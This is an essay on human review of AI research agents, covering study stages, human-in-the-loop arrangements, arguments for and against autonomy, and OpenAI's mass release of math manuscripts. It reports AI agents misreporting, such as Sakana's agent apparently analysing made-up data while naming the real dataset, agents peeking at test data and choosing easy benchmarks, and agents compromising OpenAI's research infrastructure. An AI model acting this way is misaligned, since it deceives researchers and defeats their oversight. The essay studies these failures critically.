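# Human review of AI in scientific research: what it requires and which errors it catches

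## What AI does in research and where a human can check it

In human review of AI in research, a person examines an AI system's output, such as a set of labels, a statistical analysis or a draft paper, and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text or computer code in response to written instructions. Scientists use them at every stage from the first literature search to the last round of peer review. In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, Noble (2026) assumes that all AI models make errors, typically because of gaps and skews in the training data or a poor fit between model and data, and she wants the thinking in science to remain a human responsibility.

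In an invented example, a hospital team wants to know whether patients on a new blood-pressure drug get dizzy more often than patients on the old one. The evidence is in 10,000 clinic notes, which doctors type as free text after appointments. At three minutes a note, one person would need 500 hours to read them, so the team has a language model read every note and label dizziness as present or absent. An AI agent then joins the labels to the patients' ages and prescriptions, runs a regression (a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once) and drafts the paper.

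### The stages of a study

A data-driven study starts with a question, and AI systems now propose questions as well as search the literature for answers. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a research goal in ordinary language, generates hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. Other agents plan the experiment. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists CRISPR GPT, which drafts laboratory protocols for gene editing. A scientist can check a list of hypotheses by asking whether each one is new and whether it deserves a month of laboratory time. Newness is hard to judge because Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature and can miss work behind paywalls. Gottweis and colleagues add that it lacks access to negative results. If a paywalled trial had already settled the dizziness question,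 a reviewer who trusted the system's literature summary would not find out.

The next stage is gathering data. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* describes a supervising agent that splits a goal, finding existing drugs that might treat spinal muscular atrophy, into smaller jobs. One agent queries the medical literature while another retrieves gene-activity data from public archives. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system whose master agent coordinates a whole study with human participants. Clinic notes differ from public archives because the patients have rights over them. Noble reports that health research is moving from sending raw data between partners to letting approved analysts work on the data where they are stored. For the hospital team, the check at this stage comes before the AI produces any output. Someone has to decide whether the notes may go to an outside company's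 model or whether the model must run on the hospital's own machines.

The clinic study relies on AI most for cleaning and labelling. A doctor can verify any single label in three minutes by reading the note, but verifying all of them would take the 500 hours that the model was supposed to save. The team will therefore check some labels and use them to infer how accurate the rest are. How well that works depends on which labels it picks.

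In the analysis stage, an agent writes code, runs it and uses the output to decide what to run next. Finch, the data-analysis agent inside a system called Robin, does this in a notebook that a person can open and read. Its results can differ between runs on identical data and instructions (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*), so Robin can launch ten separate runs and combine them. Human analysts also disagree when the data leave room for judgement. An outsider's ability to check the work afterwards depends on what the developers publish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems, most of them for computational research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to matter much, but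 a reviewer of such work can usually read the code and often cannot see what it did in a particular run.

A language model can draft a paper in minutes. Checking the draft is slow and dull because a person has to compare each number in the text with the output it came from, and each citation with the work it cites.

The last stage is peer review, in which other scientists judge the paper for a journal or conference. Noble writes that many fields have more submissions than their reviewers can handle, and that publishers are exploring whether language models can help. Peer reviewers also have the least information of anyone who checks the work. According to Noble, they cannot rerun the AI models in a paper and have to trust the authors' description. They may not even know that an AI system did the work. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes Carl, a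 system from the company Autoscience Institute that produced four papers with varying amounts of human input. Three of them passed double-blind review for an AI conference, and the reviewers did not know that Carl was an AI system.

### Tools, agents and the place of the person

The labelling model in the clinic study is a tool. It receives a note and an instruction, returns a label and stops, and the team decides everything else. The system that runs the regression is a research agent, an AI system that chooses its own next step in at least one stage of research. Ding and colleagues use nearly the same definition, which excludes single prompts where a person directs every step.

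A reviewer can check each of a tool's outputs against its source. With an agent, the reviewer also has to check its decisions, such as dropping patients with no recorded age, or trying four versions of the regression and reporting one. Every later step depends on these decisions, and the finished paper may not mention any of them.

A separate distinction is whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or correct the system's work before it takes effect. For example, the hospital's statistician reads the agent's analysis plan, and nothing runs until she signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In this case, the agent works through the night, and the statistician follows its log and can shut it down. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026)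 makes nearly the same distinction. It describes the person as necessary for an in-the-loop system to function, and on-the-loop monitoring as optional.

Watching an AI system also requires seeing its choices in time to intervene, which a log alone doesn't ensure. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) notes that existing systems tend to work in batches that take hours per research cycle, which rules out real-time guidance, and presents a system that responds within minutes. A statistician who sees the agent's choices only at the end of a six-hour batch is reading a finished analysis, even if she is nominally on the loop.

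Under full autonomy, nobody approves or watches any step between the goal and the result. Fully autonomous research is older than language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a machine that generated hypotheses from a computer model of its field, designed experiments, ran them with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and repeated the cycle. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in yeast. The full cycle was possible so early partly because Adam's field was extremely narrow.

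One study can mix all of these arrangements. The hospital team might approve the regression line by line without opening any of the notes behind the labels. "A human was in the loop" then applies to the analysis but not the labels, so the phrase means little unless the stage is specified.

### Bias, privacy and security

A biased result is systematically off in one direction. Suppose that half of the 10,000 notes concern patients on the old drug and half concern patients on the new one, and that 1,000 patients in each half were dizzy. The true rate is 20% for both drugs. But most patients on the new drug attend a clinic whose doctors write "unsteady" or "room spinning" where others write "dizzy". The model finds 900 of the 1,000 dizzy patients on the old drug and only 600 of the 1,000 on the new one, and it makes no other mistakes. The labelled rates are then 18% for the old drug and 12%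 for the new one, so the paper's finding that the new drug cuts dizziness by a third is false even though the code is correct. Adding ten times as many notes from the same clinics would leave the false gap unchanged and make it look more certain.

A privacy error exposes data about a person to someone who has no right to see it. For example, the drafting agent might illustrate the findings with a line from one note about a 91-year-old beekeeper who fell in the town's only pharmacy. Even without her name, many people in the town would recognize her. The paper could contain this error even if every figure in it were correct.

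Security errors damage data, code or computer systems, or open them to outsiders. To run its regression, the agent might download a software package containing hostile code that gives a stranger access to the hospital's server. Installing software is ordinary for an agent; Ghareeb and colleagues mention that Finch installs extra packages when it needs them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a real security failure with a different cause. On 20 July 2026, the company temporarily shut down the service that its model training ran on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

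When an AI agent makes an ordinary analytic mistake, a person can find the faulty line of code, fix it and rerun the analysis. For example, hospital databases often store a missing age as 999, and an agent that reads 999 as an age will get the regression wrong. Other analytic failures are stranger. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues gave Sakana AI's research agent, AI Scientist-v2, a dataset with noise deliberately added to make near-perfect accuracy impossible. The agent reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. Undark reports that it had apparently run some analyses on data it had made up, while its write-up named the original dataset.

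These categories can overlap. An agent that drops every note without a postcode has made an analytic slip, and if the patients without postcodes are mostly homeless, the slip produces bias. The categories are still worth separating because the evidence for each is in a different place. A reviewer can find the 999 by reading the code carefully, but finding the bias requires comparing labels with notes separately for each clinic. The beekeeper is visible in the draft, but only to a reader who considers what the neighbours know. The hostile package shows up in the server's records, which few reviewers of a paper would think to request.

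### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026. The journal's press notice, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2026), presents both systems as assisting researchers rather than replacing them, with a scientist always in the loop.

Google's team had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates for laboratory testing, and three of the five reduced the survival of cancer cells. That hit rate therefore reflects both the system's ranking and the oncologists' selection. In a further test, the team gave the system no expert feedback while it built its list, but Gottweis and colleagues report that specialists still reviewed the result and picked the three drugs to test. One of the three showed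 a clear effect.

FutureHouse, the nonprofit laboratory behind Robin, claimed in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) that people executed the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The team's 2025 preprint describes human contributions beyond the physical experiments. People decided to test the top five drugs in Robin's first ranking, and they replaced the test material Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads because those were available. A person aligned the raw genetic sequences before Finch analysed them, and Finch depended heavily on instructions from domain experts to produce reliable results.

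A person also analysed some of the same data independently. Robin's main find was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that it proposed for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Finch's analysis found that the drug raised the rate at which retinal cells swallowed the beads 7.5-fold, while the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, except that the human also subtracted background signal. That signal was minimal, so subtracting it does not obviously explain the more than fourfold difference between the figures. The human figure is not necessarily right, but someone who had only Finch's output would have had no reason to doubt the 7.5-fold increase.

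Both papers describe systems that used models already old by the time *Nature* published the work. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The papers probably understate what an agent could do unaided by the autumn of 2026.

More recently, on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had met the goal by its own metrics, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that this figure counts work handed to agents, not researchers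 whom agents could replace.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also intervened during individual tasks. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier sorted tasks into successes and failures, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

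## The argument that AI should assist researchers and not replace them

People at OpenAI still often step in while agents do research. They may need to because of temporary weaknesses in the technology, or this may be how research should work however good the agents become. Those who want AI to assist scientists without replacing them often believe both. Their arguments concern reliability, accountability, understanding, values and skill.

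*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes a stronger form of this view. It places AI agents of every kind on a scale of autonomy and concludes that at the top of the scale the risks outweigh the benefits. Most of the writers below make the weaker claim that a person should stay in charge of the research, whatever an agent does.

### Reliability

When AI systems do research, they make mistakes, some of which only an expert in the field will notice. An expert therefore has to check the work before anyone relies on it.

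OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a post about its attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* gives examples from agents that ran machine-learning experiments. In one case, the agent failed to recognise that a depth setting of 50,000 was absurd for a job limited to six hours of computing. In another, the agent went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method it was trying to beat, performed 95% below established benchmarks, so beating it would have shown nothing.

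An experienced researcher would probably have stopped both experiments. But the number of errors that only experts notice can fall. For example, a short program could compare a baseline with the published figure. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* attributes part of the problem to missing tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists gain through practice and rarely write down. It describes "agent skills", often simple text files, that tell an agent how to perform a task. An expert who records her checks in such a file may not need to do them herself next time.

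Experts can also miss errors because a finished paper may not show them. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on work with collaborators at Carnegie Mellon, describes systems that look at the test data during training, which is like seeing the exam questions in advance. The systems also choose easier benchmarks over representative ones.

### Accountability

Someone has to be accountable for a published result, which means explaining it, responding to criticism, and correcting the record if it is wrong. Nobody can blame an AI system or discipline it in any way that matters to it, so a person has to take responsibility for the work.

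Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI should assist researchers and not replace them, and concludes that agents do not qualify as authors. Scientists who use agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the research. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* says more bluntly that a scientist can't use "the AI said so" as an excuse.

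Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) note in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* that ethical and legal rules about research errors separate honest mistakes from those made knowingly or recklessly. Because an AI system has no moral agency, all of its mistakes could pass as honest ones. When Sakana AI's agent apparently analysed data it had made up, nobody could sensibly charge it with fabrication, and the rule against fabrication applies to no one if no person is responsible for the agent's work.

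One weakness of this argument is that "a person" is too narrow, since a company or a university can also retract a paper and pay for the damage. A more serious weakness is that a person can accept responsibility for work she has no means of checking. The hospital's statistician could sign the dizziness paper after reading only the abstract. Journals would then know whom to call if it turned out to be wrong, but the paper would be no more accurate for having her signature. Accountability gives her a reason to check carefully, but she also needs the time and the access to do so.

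### Understanding

The best-known argument about understanding comes from the anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They assume that science aims at understanding as well as output. They argue that people who trust AI tools to overcome their own limits are prone to think they understand more than they do, and that a field in which everyone trusts similar tools will ask a narrower range of questions. They conclude that scientists could produce more while understanding less.

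Messeri and Crockett describe four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An Oracle summarizes the literature and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate replaces human participants or supplies artificial data. A Quant, such as the hospital's labelling model, processes large datasets. An Arbiter judges papers and grant proposals.

They then describe three illusions. Under the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist thinks she understands something more deeply than she does. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. For example, the hospital team might believe it has studied the new drug's side effects when it has studied only the ones that doctors type into notes. No labelling model will find a sexual side effect that patients are too embarrassed to mention. Under the illusion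 of objectivity, scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects the standpoints of its developers and training data.

This narrowing happens across a whole field. In an interview in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett compares it to growing a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives that can destroy all of it. If thousands of teams use one model, a flaw in that model can affect all their results. Research may also drift towards questions that models handle well. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, observes that models appear most capable in fields such as programming and mathematics, where even the hardest questions have verifiably correct answers.

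The evidence for the psychological premise is indirect. Messeri and Crockett cite research in which people with a search engine overestimated their own knowledge, and students who used AI assistants overestimated their grasp of a topic. Neither finding is about professional scientists working in their own field. Scientists have also always relied on what other people know, and Messeri and Crockett treat that reliance as a strength when it is well placed.

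Even if the argument is right, a human reviewer is an odd remedy for the illusion, because the illusion is in the reviewer's mind. Crockett wants to keep humans involved because people with varied training and experience spot each other's false assumptions. A single statistician approving the output of the same model that everyone else uses would not provide that variety.

### Values

Research involves choices that measurement can't settle, such as which questions deserve funding and how much risk is acceptable. People have to live with the results of these choices, so an AI system may inform them but people should make them. Resnik and colleagues call their version of this position explicitly anthropocentric, because they regard science as a human practice with a social and moral context.

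Suppose the new drug in the clinic study really did prevent more strokes but made two more patients in every hundred dizzy. An agent could estimate both effects. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how bad a fall from dizziness would be for someone who lives alone, compared with a stroke that may never come. A model might predict what most patients would choose, but that would not give anyone the right to choose for them.

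Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026) describes a system that computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos and his colleague Finale Doshi-Velez worked on to help doctors choose antidepressants for patients whose earlier drugs had not helped. Its suggestions did not make the doctors more accurate. After several years, the team concluded that it had been solving the wrong problem. The doctors had realised that the tool was drawing their attention away from patients, and that they made a difference by talking to patients until the patients were invested in the treatment.

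An agent told to improve prescriptions would presumably have kept improving prescriptions. But the people in this story also chose the wrong question, and they stayed with it for years. Even if the values argument is right about who is entitled to choose, those people may still choose badly. Scientists are also not the only people whose values count in practice. Mol notes that pressure to impress investors affects which problems AI companies take on.

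### Skill

People develop and maintain the skill to check research by doing research. If they delegate all of it, they will eventually lose the ability to check it. Resnik and colleagues list deskilling among the ethical problems that autonomous AI creates for research. Elena Glassman, who founded a Harvard centre for human-driven AI with Gajos and others, told the Harvard Gazette that products which speed people up in the moment might degrade their knowledge over time, which some call cognitive debt. Undark reports that critics fear AI scientists could displace the next generation of researchers. That would leave fewer experts to check research later.

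A hospital statistician knows that 999 in an age column can mean the age is missing, perhaps because she once spent a week cleaning a database by hand. A trainee who has only received clean tables from an AI agent might not think to check for such codes.

However, people often give up skills without harm. Few statisticians, for example, could still work out a regression with pencil and paper. The argument is persuasive only for skills people still need to check AI's work, and only for people who haven't yet learned them. It supports limiting what trainees delegate more strongly than it supports making experienced analysts do routine work. So far, it also rests more on experts' concerns than on measurements of scientists who lost the ability to check.

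### What 17 scientists told Ai2

Working scientists draw these lines in different places. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published on 25 November 2026, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2, which develops AI models and scientific tools, found them through a network from its earlier survey work. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), Ai2 called the study exploratory and did not present it as a survey of scientific opinion.

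Ai2 identified five dimensions of trust. Validation means that researchers can check the work, and transparency means that they can see how the system produced it. Privacy means protecting sensitive information, objectivity means recognizing bias, and accountability concerns who verifies the findings and takes responsibility for them. By these criteria, an accurate result could still be unusable, for example because the agent opened confidential files to get it.

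Many participants welcomed AI help with time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and handling repetitive administration. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. Several checked AI answers against the original publications because they worried about subtle mistakes and tools that retrieve only the studies favouring a hypothesis.

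The scientists did not agree on which tasks AI should take on. A biologist chose not to ask it for research ideas, but an anthropologist thought it could be useful for writing routine accounts of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach. Some scientists welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about giving AI other people's unpublished work. A political scientist feared that restrictions on what AI systems can discuss might obstruct research on political violence, so that an AI company's view of acceptable risk would limit what scholars can study. The group was divided between excitement about faster scientific progress and what Ai2 calls existential concern about the role of human scientists.

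*From Overload to Insights* (2026) found more agreement about a particular agent for analysing complex data. Participants were willing to rely on it when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. These conditions are reasonable and make scientists more comfortable with the agent, but they may not help scientists find more errors.

### The case for autonomy

The first argument for letting AI systems work alone is that the people who would supervise them also make mistakes. Resnik and colleagues, who favour human oversight, acknowledge that scientists build biases into their study designs, mostly unintentionally, and that honest errors such as contaminated samples and mislabelled data are frequent. People also overstate what AI has done. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the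 mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Bloom's correction is consistent with the reliability argument, but a person made the false claim, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

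People are also slow. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, write that thorough investigations often need ten or a hundred times as many experiments as people can carry out. In closed-loop science, an AI system forms a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to form the next one with little human intervention. Zenil and colleagues model the time that a mixed team needs for a cycle as

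T(H+M) = T(H) + T(M) + C

where T(H) is human time, T(M) is machine time and C is the time spent coordinating the two. They expect C to be small in a field like materials design and large in medicine or social science.

Suppose the model in the clinic study labels all 10,000 notes in one hour and the statistician checks 300 of them at three minutes each. The total is 16 hours plus coordination, compared with 500 hours to read every note by hand and one hour for the model alone. Checking always adds time, so comparing speeds can't show whether the 15 hours of checking were worthwhile. Zenil and colleagues accept that speed isn't all that matters and also ask for measurements of how errors spread.

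They also claim, more ambitiously, that requiring human approval could stop science from reaching some true results, because a reviewer who rejects whatever looks implausible will also reject discoveries that look implausible. Their analogy is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who studied the program AlphaZero's games and adopted strategies that classical theory would not have suggested. He benefited from these strategies without reconstructing the reasons behind them. Requiring human approval at every step may confine research to ideas that people already find natural.

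The analogy makes closed-loop science look somewhat better than it is, because most experiments, unlike chess games, don't end with a result that nobody disputes. Zenil and colleagues themselves say that AI's most prominent successes have come in well-bounded fields with clear measures of performance, and that these successes have not produced new fundamental laws of nature. They recommend graded autonomy, in which systems act alone where data are plentiful and risks are low, and people continue to oversee interpretation elsewhere.

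### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The case for removing human review is strongest in mathematics, because a computer can do part of the checking. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. In August 2026, OpenAI announced AI-generated solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the results as solving, or making substantial progress on, these problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. None contained "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.

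Rereading the proof steps that Lean has checked would add almost nothing, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. If someone defined a term too narrowly, Lean could certify a correct proof of a less interesting theorem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* also notes that independent mathematicians still need to assess the assumptions and significance of formally verified results.

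The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 had no computer-verified proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that unformalised results could contain errors.

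Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on that argument. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits experts. Lean, a proof assistant, would have rejected a step containing such an error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

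People could not check the rest nearly as fast as the model had written them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one of them had been formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such texts is understandable, but it would also discard any correct proof that was badly written.

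Supporters of autonomy can fairly point out that the model may have settled hundreds of open questions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, though he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the model reached results that people might not have looked for, as Zenil and colleagues hoped, but it also made choices about what to study that, under the values argument, should be left to people.

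Supporters of human review can point to the three withdrawals and to the hundreds of results that still need an expert. Their case is stronger outside mathematics, where no program can prove that "room spinning" in a clinic note means dizziness, or that patients told their doctors everything.

### Deciding and catching errors

Only some of these arguments depend on AI systems being unreliable. The reliability argument depends on it entirely, and no longer applies to the individual steps of a complete Lean proof. Where the reliability argument doesn't apply, the skill argument mostly doesn't either, because people don't need to stay able to find errors that no longer occur. The skill argument still applies to the extent that people need expertise for other reasons, such as explaining a result they have signed.

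The accountability and values arguments would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. It still could not bear blame, and it would have no more right than a flawed system to decide how many falls a prevented stroke is worth. Messeri and Crockett say their worries about understanding would also persist with better models, and might grow as the tools became more convincing.

However, none of the arguments that survive requires anyone to inspect an AI system's output line by line. The accountability argument requires a responsible person or institution with the power to correct the record. The values argument requires people to set the goals and decide how much risk is acceptable, and the argument from understanding requires a field with varied people and methods. Only the reliability argument requires a reviewer who finds mistakes, and people who make it usually take for granted that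 an expert who looks will find them.

The argument that a human should decide doesn't show that a human will catch the errors. The hospital's statistician could make every decision that the arguments reserve for her, from choosing the question and approving the analysis plan to putting her name on the paper, and could also read every line of code. The paper would still report that the new drug cuts dizziness by a third, because none of this involved comparing the labels with the notes from the clinic whose doctors write "unsteady". People with the authority to overrule a machine also don't always use it when they should. Zenil and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82% to 45.5% when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions.

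## The forms of human review and the rules that demand them

A reviewer can find an error only if it shows up in what she examines. The hospital's statistician might examine a two-page plan, a single command, a finished table, the code or the notes themselves, and an obvious mistake in one of these can be invisible in another.

Suppose five things go wrong in the clinic study. The labelling model misses many dizzy patients at the clinic whose doctors write "unsteady". The agent treats the code 999 as an age. It runs four versions of the regression and reports only the most striking one. It installs a software package containing malicious code, and its draft quotes the note about the 91-year-old beekeeper. Before publication, the study could go through six forms of review.

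### Approving the plan

Before the agent starts, the statistician receives a short document that lists the question, the notes to include, the definition of dizziness, the regression and where the software will run. She checks it against what she knows about the drug and the hospital's data, asks for changes and signs it. Changing a decision at this stage takes almost no work because nobody has acted on it yet.

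She can prevent the 999 error here if she remembers how the database stores missing ages and adds a line about it. A signed plan that names one regression also gives people something to compare the paper with later, which could expose the other three. Ding and colleagues similarly propose preregistration for research agents, in which researchers record and date their hypotheses before testing them. But someone has to make the comparison, and signing the plan doesn't ensure that anyone will.

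The remaining errors arise only when the software runs. "Label dizziness as present or absent" is a reasonable instruction, and the statistician would see a problem with it only if she knew how the doctors at that clinic write.

### Approving each action

An agent can also stop before every step and wait for permission. The statistician then sees one request at a time, such as a command to open a file or install a package, sometimes with the agent's reason for it. She approves or refuses, and a log records her answer. This review is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. If the agent tried to send the notes to an outside server, she could refuse and keep them in the hospital, while reading the paper a month later would be too late to stop the transfer.

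The request contains little beyond the action itself. She would see the package's name and version number, but a hostile package can have an ordinary name. The four regressions would arrive as separate requests, each sensible on its own. To catch the problem, she would have to remember the first three and ask why the agent had requested a fourth.

This also takes a lot of time. At one minute each, 200 requests take more than three hours, and many people would start approving them without reading. Approving 10,000 labels properly would mean reading every note. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) give a definition of "human in the loop" in which a person intervenes in every decision cycle of a system, and add that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". This definition is stricter than the usual one, which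 doesn't require approval at every step.

Few research agents seem to require human approval this often. Among ten systems that Ding and colleagues present as representative, two had people approve individual steps. In six others, people chose the topic or supplied a template or an earlier paper to build on. The last two had no point for human input.

### Reading the output

When most people hear that a human checked an AI system's work, they probably imagine someone reading the output. The statistician receives the finished draft, checks that its numbers are plausible and consistent, edits the text and signs as an author. She can see the beekeeper in the draft and delete the quotation. She can also see the dizziness rates of 18% and 12%, but nothing about them looks wrong.

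The 999 error is hard to see in a table. If the patients' real average age is 60 and 2% of the ages are missing, counting each 999 as an age raises the average to about 79, which is high but plausible for people who take blood-pressure drugs. The statistician can't tell from the average alone whether the patients are elderly or 200 of the ages are false.

Wang and Wang (2026) studied this problem with a coding agent in *The Observability Gap*. They use the term "observability gap" for cases where a failure starts in the code or its execution, but the reviewer sees only the result. Different causes can produce the same result, so the reviewer can't identify the cause from the result alone.

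Their agent worked in Blender, a program for making 3D scenes. It had to write a script that placed a house in the middle of the scene, with two or three trees and one or two cars around it. A human evaluator looked only at the finished picture and judged whether all the objects were present, stood on the ground, had plausible sizes and were clear of one another. The agent then used the evaluator's comments to revise its work.

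Wang and Wang gave the agent increasingly detailed instructions across three groups of ten runs, from general goals to named algorithms. None of the 30 runs met all four criteria. The agent's functions for clearing the scene, importing objects and lighting closely resembled a human engineer's, so poor programming alone does not explain the failures.

The clearest failure came in the group with the most detailed instructions, which told the agent to check for collisions with all objects in the scene. The ground counted as an object, and anything standing on it touches it, so the program rejected every position it tried until time ran out, and the picture contained no trees or cars. After the evaluator reported that objects were missing, the agent reorganized its code. The trees and cars appeared, but the agent had left the house out of the collision check, so objects overlapped. When the evaluator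 reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the check, including the ground, and the original failure returned.

The evaluator's comments accurately described the symptoms, but the evaluator could not tell from the picture that the ground was the cause.

Wang and Wang then added one instruction to the task description, which was to leave the ground out of the collision checks. In three fresh tests, the agent reached a successful scene within three cycles each time. The evaluator still saw only pictures, so the tests show how much this fact about the code helped, but not whether an evaluator with access to the code would have discovered it. The comparison is uneven because Wang and Wang stopped the unsuccessful groups after two cycles. They used one task, one evaluator and one family of models, so the success rates are weak evidence about other agents. Their account of how the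 failures alternated is still convincing because it connects each failure to a specific fault that was not visible in the picture.

They describe the result as a paradox. Reviewing only the output saves work but may not help the agent fix anything, while more useful feedback requires the inspection that the arrangement was meant to avoid. As a compromise, they suggest giving the reviewer a summary of the run, including details such as how often the program retried a placement or ran out of time. In the clinic study, a line reporting 200 patients over the age of 120 would let the statistician find the 999 error without reading any code.

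### Reading the code

A code reviewer receives the agent's scripts and ideally also its prompts, a list of the packages it installed and a log of everything it ran. She follows the data from the original file to the final table and signs off on the version she has read. To find the 999 error, she has to notice that no line in the script marks 999 as missing. The package list would at least show her that the agent had installed a package she didn't recognize.

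The final script might contain only the fourth regression. She would need the log to find the other three, and outside reviewers often can't get one. Ding and colleagues counted how many of the 24 runnable systems in their survey came with each kind of information:

| What the developers disclosed | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person enters the process | 21 |
| Code | 20 |
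| Prompts | 17 |
| How they selected the results they reported | 16 |
| Random seeds or records of runs | 9 |
| A method for checking that results are new | 9 |

The counts of released materials are more reliable than those of selection and novelty checks. One person read the papers and coded all the systems. A second person recoded ten of them from the abstracts alone, and agreed with the first on 90% of judgements about released materials but only 60% of those about selection and novelty checks. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code would run. Even so, the gap between 20 systems with code and nine with seeds or run records is large, and it depends on the more reliable judgements.

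Even a complete log would not make the biased labels obvious. The script correctly sends each note to the labelling model and stores the answer. The mistake happens inside the model, where the reviewer has no code to read. She might suspect a problem if the prompt asked only about the word "dizzy", which is a good reason to ask for the prompts as well as the scripts.

### Repeating the analysis

A second person can rerun the agent's code on the same data and compare the results. This would expose numbers that never came from the data, such as those Sakana AI's agent apparently reported. It would not catch the 999 error, because the rerun would reproduce it.

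A better test is for a second analyst to write her own code from the plan, without looking at the agent's code. She is unlikely to make the same mistake with the missing ages, and if her estimate differs, the team has to find out why. The human analysis that disagreed with Robin's was this kind of check. The second analyst signs her own result and does not have to approve the agent's.

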